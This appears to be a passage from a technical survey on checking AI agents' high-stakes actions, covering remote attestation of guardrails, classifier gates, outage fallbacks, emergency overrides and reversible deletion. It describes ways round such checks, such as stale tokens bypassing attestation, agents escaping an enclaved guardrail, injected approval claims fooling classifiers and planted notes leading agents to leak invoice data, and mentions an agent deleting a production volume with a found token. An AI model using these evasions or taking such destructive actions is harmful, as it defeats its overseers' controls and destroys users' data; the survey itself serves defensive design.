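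Now suppose a developer removes the prompt from the client's code. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes the basic defence. Modified software produces a different measurement, so verification fails. The developer could try several ways around this:

| What the developer tries | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Runs the modified client in the TEE | The verifier refuses because the measurement is wrong |
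| Runs it outside the TEE and writes a report with the right measurement | The verifier refuses because the report lacks a valid hardware signature |
| Sends a genuine report from yesterday | The verifier refuses because the report contains an old nonce |
| Forwards a fresh report from a genuine client on another machine | The verifier accepts the report, but the broker refuses the deletion because the modified client cannot sign with the genuine client's key |
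| Sends the deletion straight to the cloud provider with an old access token | The provider deletes the volume if it still accepts the token |

The last attempt succeeds because the cloud provider never asks for a report, so using a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS would bypass attestation. Under RFC 9334, the relying party treats an attester as non-compliant until it receives a valid result. The design therefore fails closed, but only for requests that go through the relying party.

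A report also doesn't show who is using the client, because an outsider can get a valid one by running a genuine copy on similar hardware. Birkholz and colleagues describe a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The broker must therefore identify the user and the machine in addition to checking the report.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

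*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies remote attestation to the safety checks of agents that developers run as online services, such as chatbots. A developer may claim that a guardrail screens the agent's answers and tool calls, but users cannot see whether it runs. The developer may also want to keep the agent's instructions secret, which rules out public inspection of the whole system.

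The design measures the guardrail and leaves the agent private:

1. A public wrapper program *f*, which contains the guardrail *g*, starts in an enclave. The hardware records its measurement *m*.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which is not part of the measurement.
3. The wrapper applies the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers.
4. For an input *x* and a response *r*, the enclave produces a signed document containing *m* and the hash d = Hash(x, r).
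5. The user computes the expected measurement from the wrapper's published code, recomputes the hash and verifies the signature.

If everything matches, the user knows that the published guardrail ran when the agent produced the response. The prototype used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. Inside the enclave, OpenClaw could reach a language model only through a local server that applied the guardrail.

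The researchers tested the prototype by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 trials, and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. This is good evidence that the implementation detects tampering, but none of these trials tested whether harmful content could get past an intact guardrail.

Running in the enclave made the agent slower by about a quarter to two-fifths:

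| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Response in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Response in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Creating the signed document took another 0.1 seconds, and verifying it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw, mainly because the whole guardrail environment has to fit in the enclave's memory. The difference is about $131 over a 30-day month, which is small for a company protecting its production data but perhaps not for a hobbyist with a chat bot.

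The guardrails were much less reliable than the proofs. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and 59% of its warnings were correct. Loki caught 81% of false statements, and 71% of its warnings were correct. A user could therefore receive a valid proof for an unsafe answer that the guardrail missed. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and look for inputs that get past it. Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety, and recommend that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and accepts.

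Llama Guard, the model that made the judgement, ran on an outside service, so the measurement covered the code that called it but not the model itself. Users have to decide whether to trust such services. An attested version of Claude Code's auto mode would have the same gap if its classifier ran on another machine.

The private agent creates another gap because it runs in the same enclave as the guardrail. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run arbitrary commands there, the agent may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper could accept only agents written as text instructions, with no executable code. That would work for a bot that answers questions, but a coding agent has to run programs. Its shell would be safer in a separate virtual machine that holds no credentials for deletion.

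### What can change after the measurement

A measurement normally describes software as it was when it loaded, but an attacker may change the software later. Online games have a similar problem because a cheating player controls the computer and wants to run a modified client. *TPM-Attest* (2026) addresses this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs reports about them. The system measures files when Linux opens or runs them, so it can detect an altered game file but not code that a cheat inserts into the game's memory after launch, a limit the paper's tests confirmed.

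A TEE makes such changes harder because it keeps other programs out of the protected memory. An attacker may still exploit flaws in the measured program through ordinary input. Prompt injection works without changing the program, so every measurement still matches.

Researchers have proposed several partial remedies. *PDRIMA* (2025) re-measures long-running software at set intervals and can block a call if the result has changed. But it hashes only the parts of a program that should stay fixed, so it would miss changes to data that the program normally updates. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) protects the measuring code even if an attacker takes over the application around it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within its authorized job, and also examines patterns across a computer cluster.

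Birkholz and colleagues point out that the attester's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence, so even new evidence can be out of date by the time it is checked. A nonce limits the age of the signature but not the age of the measurement. If the client started three weeks ago, the hardware can sign today's nonce together with a three-week-old measurement. For an irreversible action, the broker should require a fresh report and, where possible, a recently started client that performs only that action.

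### Does the report belong to this action?

A valid report about the client can still accompany the wrong action. Jin and colleagues' main design prevents this by hashing the input together with the response, but their demonstration on the messaging service Telegram leaves out the input. When a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched digital token and the agent advises against it, the signed data contain the advice but not the question.

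This does little harm in the example, because the advice repeats the important details. A safety check that answers only "allowed" would be a different matter. Somebody could obtain that answer for the staging volume and present it with a request to delete the production volume. The signed data should therefore include a hash *h* of the exact action, so that the verifier expects

d = H(n, k, h).

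*KNOX* (2026) produces a signed statement for each step of an agent's run, including every model call, decision and stop. It also ties the policy to the user's prompt and the rules the system derived it from, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive one.

Even if a hardware report includes the action, it doesn't prove that a person approved it. Malware outside the TEE might have clicked "approve", so an action that requires a person's consent still needs that person's signature.

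### VET

In *VET Your Agent* (2025), Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues mostly verify an agent's communications instead of measuring its client. The adversary in VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) is the host, meaning whoever controls the machine the agent runs on. If investors entrust money to a trading agent, for example, the host could replace the agent's decision with its own and claim that the agent made it.

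Each agent has an Agent Identity Document, which lists its language model and tools and specifies how to verify each one. A hash of this document is the agent's identity. To authenticate an output, the host supplies proofs for the model and tool calls that led to it. The verifier checks each proof and confirms that the calls fit together as one run of the declared agent.

Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined check is sound if each component's proof system is sound. This holds only against attackers that every system can withstand. A trading agent with strong proofs for its model but weak ones for its price data is therefore only as trustworthy as the price data.

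For calls to commercial language models, the paper recommends Web Proofs:

1. The host and an independent notary jointly set up an encrypted connection to the model provider. Neither can complete the connection alone.
2. The host sends the request and reads the reply. The notary helps with the encryption but cannot read either one.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which fixes its contents without revealing them.
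4. The host shows the verifier the relevant parts of the exchange and keeps secrets such as its access key hidden.

The model provider does not have to change anything. A faster alternative is a TEE proxy, a relay that runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), forwards each request and signs a record of the exchange. But the relay handles the request in readable form, so a flaw in the TEE could expose the access key. The paper therefore recommends TEE proxies mainly for public data.

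Grigor and colleagues measured both methods with short, fixed-size messages:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
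| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

With Web Proofs, the first message took 1.16 to 1.77 times as long as a direct call, and the 32nd took 1.93 to 7.89 times as long. The paper describes the overhead as typically less than three times the direct call, but four of the five models exceeded that by the 32nd message. The overhead grows because the host resends the whole conversation with each request. Summarising older messages would reduce it, but a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls would still become noticeably slower. Several extra seconds hardly matter for an agent that makes a few important decisions a day.

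Proving the model's computation directly would be much slower. The paper cites a cryptographic proof that takes about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 parameters, and even the smaller Mistral model has about 3 billion.

Grigor and colleagues also built VeriTrade, an agent that trades digital currencies. It fetches prices and other market data through a TEE proxy and uses Web Proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through a TEE proxy. They chose the slower method to keep the model's instructions and the access key out of the proxy.

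The notary has to be honest and keep its signing key secret, because anyone with that key could forge proofs. VET also assumes that the model provider and the other outside services work as declared. It does not guarantee freshness, so a host can reuse an old proof. A host can also withhold results it dislikes. If an agent proposes a certain trade in 5% of runs, a host that runs it 50 times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting that proposal at least once. The host can then show only that run, with a genuine proof.

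VET can show that a safety check ran only if the agent's identity document includes the check as a component. At PocketOS, it might have proved that the agent requested the deletion, but the request would still have been a mistake.

### What each design requires people to trust

A check on an attested client needs a larger trusted computing base than a check at the server, because it relies on the client as well as the server. The server has to work correctly in both designs, since it carries out the deletion and, with attestation, must refuse clients that fail it.

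| Part | Rule at the server | Attested client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server, its rules and its administrators | Yes | Yes |
| Processor, firmware and the manufacturer's signing keys | Only the server's own hardware | The client's hardware as well |
| Client's operating system, settings and program | No | Yes, for everything inside the TEE |
| Verifier and its list of good measurements | No | Yes |

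The verifier can add a lot of software that must itself be trusted. *TrustMee* (2026) notes that existing verifiers rely on large libraries that run with full privileges on the verifier's machine, including OpenSSL, which has had serious security flaws. A flaw in one of these libraries could let an attacker take over the machine that decides which clients to trust. An attacker who compromises the manufacturer's process for installing signing keys may also be able to forge reports without touching the verifier.

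A rule that the server can evaluate by itself, such as "nobody may delete a volume that a database is using", belongs at the server, because attestation adds all these parts without removing any.

Physical access also matters. Birkholz and colleagues note that a company may trust a device on its own premises but not the same device in someone else's hands. Research published in 2025 showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract protected data from widely used TEEs. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), responded that such attacks were outside the scope of their protections. Attestation is therefore more convincing for a server in a guarded data centre than for a laptop that belongs to the person the check is supposed to restrain.

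### When attestation is worth its cost

Attestation is most useful when a check needs data that is not allowed to leave the device. Suppose a hospital's agent is about to send a message to an outside laboratory, and the check has to compare the message with a patient's full record. A mail server could do this only if it received the record. An attested client can make the comparison locally and send the server the message, the result and an attestation report tied to both. The server rejects any message without a valid report.

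*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a central hub decides whether an action may go ahead. Some of the facts the hub needs may come from a calculation that the agent runs on data it holds, such as a medicine dose. The hub accepts the result only with proof that it came from registered, audited code. The hub still applies the rule, and attestation supplies a fact that it could not establish by itself. This is probably the best use of attestation for high-stakes actions, because a small program with one job is much easier to audit than an agent's whole client.

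Attestation can also help people who depend on a check that someone else runs. Users of a stranger's chatbot cannot install their own guardrail on its server, so proof that the developer's guardrail is running gives them more assurance than the developer's promise. A company that uses another firm's credential broker could ask for evidence that the broker is running the version the company reviewed.

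Equipment that can cause physical harm may justify checking both the controller and its commands. RFC 9334 gives the example of industrial equipment that accepts commands only from devices and applications that pass attestation. The equipment should still enforce its own limits on temperature or pressure, because an attested controller can send a dangerous command by mistake.

Remote attestation also needs maintenance after it is set up. Each new version of the client has a new measurement, so someone has to add that measurement to the verifier's list and remove those of versions with known flaws. If the list is out of date, genuine clients stop working or vulnerable ones keep their access. For a team whose agents mostly push code and manage cloud storage, that effort would usually be better spent on branch rules, narrower credentials and separate backups.

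## What if the verifier is wrong, slow or unavailable?

Even an off-box verifier that nobody can bypass may approve a harmful action, respond slowly or be out of service. Operators can limit the damage by using exact rules where possible, deciding in advance what happens during an outage, and making actions reversible.

### Exact rules and fallible judgements

A program can answer some questions exactly from trustworthy records, but others require a judgement that may be wrong, however good the program is.

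| A program can decide exactly | A program can only estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Does this push rewrite `main`? | Is this change good for the project? |
| Is a database attached to this volume? | Does this deletion serve the user's purpose? |
| Have today's payments to this supplier passed 10,000 euros? | Is this invoice genuine? |

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies what a gate can guarantee if it must allow or block each irreversible action in advance, using a record of earlier actions. Ray requires the gate to stop every violation of a rule and never interfere with a run that obeys it. He proves that this is possible only if every violation happens at a definite step and the gate can recognise that step from its records.

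A daily limit on payments meets this condition. If the company has already paid a supplier 8,000 euros today, the gate allows another 2,000 and blocks 2,001. The rule "the recipient must later confirm every payment" does not meet it:

1. If the gate blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have arrived.
2. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never arrive, and the gate cannot take the money back.

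The gate needs information that does not exist yet, so a faster computer or better model would not help. The operator can instead require confirmation before payment, or hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, much as KAIROS defers effects.

This proof assumes that the gate receives correct answers to its factual questions. A classifier that estimates the user's purpose cannot promise that.

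### What a fallible check can promise

A fallible check typically gives each action a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Ray uses a standard result in statistics to show that, for any miss rate, the available information sets a minimum rate of false blocks. Combining several classifiers that read the same information cannot reduce the rate below that minimum, but giving the checker new information, such as when somebody last wrote to the volume, might.

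An operator can still bound the risk by choosing the threshold from known violations. Suppose a session has at most *H* actions, and the operator wants at most a δ chance of missing any violation in a session. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so a miss rate of δ/*H* per violation is low enough. For 20 actions and a 5% target, that rate is 0.25%.

This guarantee depends on three conditions:

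- Future violations must resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A new kind of mistake may score much lower.
- The 5% is an average over possible test samples and sessions. One unlucky sample can produce a threshold that performs worse.
- Nobody may tailor the text to fool the classifier. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by η, the bound becomes δ + *H*η. An increase of only one percentage point would raise the 5% in this example to 25%.

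When Ray added a short note claiming an administrator's approval, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 language models. An increase of that size pushes the bound in the 20-action example above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

The guarantee also needs many examples of violations. The standard method cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1) from *n* known violations, so certifying 0.25% requires at least 399. Ray had 35 and used half of them at a time. With a 5% target for a single action, the method made all 23 models he tested block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this result. At a 10% target, one of the better models missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

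The theorems are better supported than these experiments, because they mostly adapt established results, while the experiments used short task descriptions instead of full tool calls. In a separate test with a running agent, one gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 simulated episodes. It also blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a paired comparison of 389 cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it. Blocking an action can change what the agent tries next, so an operator should test a gate on live runs as well as recorded ones.

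### Adding up uncertain facts

A decision often depends on several uncertain facts. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate the highest risk consistent with the known probabilities, without assuming that errors are independent.

In the paper's example, an agent uses a tool to redact sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak through file A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the total chance of a leak is 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2%. Subtracting the 1.8% avoids double-counting cases in which both files leak.

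But the tool may fail on the type of data in file A. The chance of a leak through file A could then be 10%. If those leaks never coincide with sensitive data in file B, the total chance of a leak is 30%. A monitor that blocks at 30% would refuse the transfer, but would allow it if it treated the two risks as independent.

The same method helps when several smaller risks add up. Suppose an outgoing request draws on two messages, one with a 45% chance of containing company secrets and one with a 25% chance. A monitor that tests each message against a 50% limit lets both through, although the chance that at least one contains secrets could be as high as 70%.

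Calculating the exact worst case becomes too slow as the history grows, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that never underestimates it. The approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average on two sets of agent tasks. The tests used randomly generated error rates and compared the approximation with the exact worst case, so they measured its accuracy, not how many real leaks it would prevent.

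The method assumes that an attacker cannot change the tools' error rates. It also requires someone to describe how each tool passes on sensitive data, which is hard for scripts that an agent writes as it works. In long sessions, the calculated risk can drift towards 100%, and the monitor would then block almost everything. The method therefore seems best suited to short tasks with well-understood tools.

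Exact rules should set the limits on deleting the production volume. A classifier may block a deletion or send it to a person, but its approval should never override a rule such as "nobody may delete a volume with a database attached".

### When the verifier does not answer

If the verifier times out, the operator can let the action wait (fail-closed) or let it proceed (fail-open). Let *p* be the chance that an unchecked action is harmful, *L* the loss it would then cause, and *D* the cost of delaying a harmless action. Refusing is better when

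*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*.

The usual rate of harmful actions is a poor estimate of *p*, because an attacker may wait for an outage or cause one.

| Case | If the verifier is down | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment of 4,800 euros | Refuse and retry later | A late invoice is easier to fix than a fraudulent payment |
| Code deployment | Keep the current version running | Users still have a working service |
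| Emergency repair | Allow a pre-approved repair; otherwise use the override | Every minute of delay adds to the damage |

A backup verifier can shorten the wait for payments, but it should refuse them whenever it can't reach the main verifier's record of used grants.

After an outage in November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, adopted a fallback order for configuration changes. If its system cannot read a new configuration, it keeps the old one. If there is no old one, it fails open so that customers' traffic continues. Failing open makes sense for the filter involved, which detects bots, because a few unwanted visitors do less harm than an outage, but it would be a bad rule for deletions. Keeping an old configuration can also be dangerous if it restores access that an administrator has just withdrawn, so saved permissions need a maximum age.

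A faulty policy can also make the verifier unavailable. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on its 12 June 2025 outage, when a policy record with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and repeatedly crashed the service that checks such policies. The outage affected companies including OpenAI and Shopify, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Operators should introduce policy changes gradually, as they would new code.

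In an emergency, a gate can block the repair, as Meiklejohn's would have done during the concert. One remedy is to approve certain repairs in advance. "Return to the last version that passed the gate" is an exact rule that a simple backup program can apply. The rollback still needs testing, because an older version may not work with a database that the newer one has changed.

### An override that stays exceptional

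Other repairs need an emergency override, often called a "break glass" procedure. Cloudflare revised its own after global outages in November and December 2025. A safe procedure for a production system could work like this:

1. The engineer on duty requests one specific change, such as restarting the payment service. The agent may suggest the change but cannot request the override.
2. A second person approves it with a separate account and key.
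3. The override service records the request in a log that neither person can edit, and alerts the rest of the team.
4. Once the log confirms the entry, the service issues a credential that covers only this change and expires after 30 minutes.
5. Somebody who took no part in the decision reviews it the next working day.

The override must not depend on the server or login system that has failed. The log must also be outside the system under repair, or the same outage could block both the override and the log. Restoring a service rarely requires deleting its backups, so the override should not include permission to delete them.

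Claude Code's auto mode has a simpler route for actions that its classifier must never approve. According to Anthropic, the user can leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is convenient for a developer's own files, but in production it would let the person whose request was just refused override the refusal. Auto mode is stricter in unattended sessions, where Anthropic says it ends the process after repeated blocks.

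People will start using an override routinely if the normal route is too slow. The team should count its uses and treat frequent use as a fault in the gate. If engineers need the override every week to restart the same service, that restart should probably have its own exact rule.

### When reversibility is better than judgement

Making an action reversible is usually better than judging it when the judgement is unreliable, a copy is cheap, and no outsider will see the effect. Deleting a volume often meets all these conditions. Operators have several ways to do it:

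| Method | What it preserves | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft deletion | The resource disappears from use, but the data remain | The same account may be able to erase the data for good |
| Waiting period | The data remain until a deadline | Nobody may notice the mistake in time |
| Versioned storage | Earlier versions survive changes and deletions | An account with enough rights can delete old versions |
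| Protected backup | A copy that the acting account cannot delete | Changes since the last backup are lost |

Railway's 48-hour delay for deleted volumes combines soft deletion with a waiting period. In Amazon's S3 storage service, an ordinary deletion in a versioned store adds a marker and keeps the earlier versions. S3 also offers a lock that, in its strictest mode, stops even the account's owner from deleting a version before a set date. Such a lock would have protected a separate copy of PocketOS's database from the token the agent found.

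Software can also make a copy just before the action. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, each tool has a preparation step that saves whatever an undo will need. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves its structure and contents. But the system removes the copy when the agent's session commits its work, so the copy can't help with a mistake discovered later. Tools that send mail or make payments have no undo, so the system holds their calls until the agents earlier in its ordering have finished.

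Software should confirm that a saved copy exists before it relaxes a check. Waghmare and Sufi require this, and if the copy fails, the action returns to its stricter class. They replayed recorded agent runs, simulated a saved copy for 15 additions to files, and could restore the earlier contents exactly in all 15 cases. The copies removed 15 approval prompts, but 14 of those were in runs where an attacker had planted instructions. Relaxing checks on reversible actions can therefore let an attack proceed without a prompt, and the operator still has to notice it and restore the file.

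Research on recovery is thin. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None of the works it coded reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

### What a waiting period saves

Suppose a company's agents delete 2,000 volumes a year and 0.5% of these deletions, or 10 a year, are harmful. There are no other backups. Someone discovers 60% of the harmful deletions within 24 hours and 90% within 72 hours, and always restores the data in time. These rates are invented for illustration.

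If *N* is the number of deletions, *r* the harmful share, *m* the share of harmful deletions that the verifier misses, and *F*(*w*) the chance of discovery within a waiting period *w*, the expected number of permanent losses is

*N* × *r* × *m* × (1 − *F*(*w*)).

| Verifier | No waiting period | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Misses 17% of harmful deletions | 1.7 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
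| Misses 81% of harmful deletions | 8.1 | 3.24 | 0.81 |

The miss rates come from Anthropic's test of real overeager actions and from Ji and colleagues' test of ambiguous requests. With these assumptions, a 72-hour wait without a verifier loses fewer volumes than the better verifier without a wait, and combining the two loses fewer still.

The table assumes that people are equally likely to discover a harmful deletion whether or not the verifier missed it. But a deletion that a classifier labels harmless may look harmless to people too. If people discovered only half of the harmful deletions the verifier missed within 72 hours, there would be 0.85 losses a year with the better verifier instead of 0.17.

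Whether anyone notices a mistaken deletion in time also depends on what happens during the wait. If the volume keeps working until the deadline, nobody may notice until the data are gone. Soft deletion takes the volume out of use at once, which causes a recoverable outage: a program that needs the volume fails, and somebody investigates. An archive that people open once a year can still disappear without anyone noticing for months, so it needs a protected backup that lasts longer than a year.

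The waiting period fails if the agent can shorten it or empty the provider's trash. It can also cause harm when the deletion is urgent, such as when someone has published a customer list by accident. In that case, the company should remove public access immediately and apply the waiting period only to the stored copy.

A delay can stop a disclosure only before the information leaves, for example by holding an email in an outbox for ten minutes.

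### Harm built from permitted steps

Individually acceptable actions can also add up to a permanent loss. Suppose an agent deletes a volume's backup, which a gate allows because the volume still exists. The agent then deletes the volume, which the gate allows because its records list volumes as recoverable from backup. To prevent this, the gate must check that the backup still exists before allowing the second deletion.

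A gate can also forbid combinations of actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a gate that keeps a history of each session in the infrastructure, where the agent cannot edit it, and checks new actions against a list of forbidden pairs. If every forbidden outcome requires at least one listed pair, no sequence of permitted actions can produce one. The hard part is making the list complete. A history that covers only one session would also miss an agent that deletes a volume's backup in one session and the volume itself in the next.

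*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which information passes through several steps. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the final request does not reveal the problem.

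The monitor records which files contributed to each new file. It assumes that a file such as `report.csv` may contain everything its sources contained, and it returns "unknown" when the records are incomplete. In the tests, the gate blocked actions that the monitor marked as violations or unknown. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and for one agent the gate reduced the rate of harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

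People find such cases difficult even with the right information. In a study with 80 volunteers, participants approved 55.0% of harmful requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% with a complete log, and 24.2% when the display also connected the relevant steps. The benefit of connecting the steps is uncertain, because the adjusted difference ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more.

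Some violations can't be seen in any single run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free at the same times in two runs, but the assistant offers different times depending on whether another appointment is a confidential interview. Each offer looks acceptable alone, and only comparing the two runs shows that the private reason affected the result.

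Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this type. Each run could have come from an assistant that ignored the reason, so flagging it would risk a false alarm. A monitor could compare runs, but none of the six guardrail systems they surveyed does. It could also block every message after the assistant reads private details, but it would also refuse many harmless ones. A simpler solution for the scheduling assistant is to have the calendar service supply only free and busy times, so that the assistant's offers cannot depend on reasons it never received.
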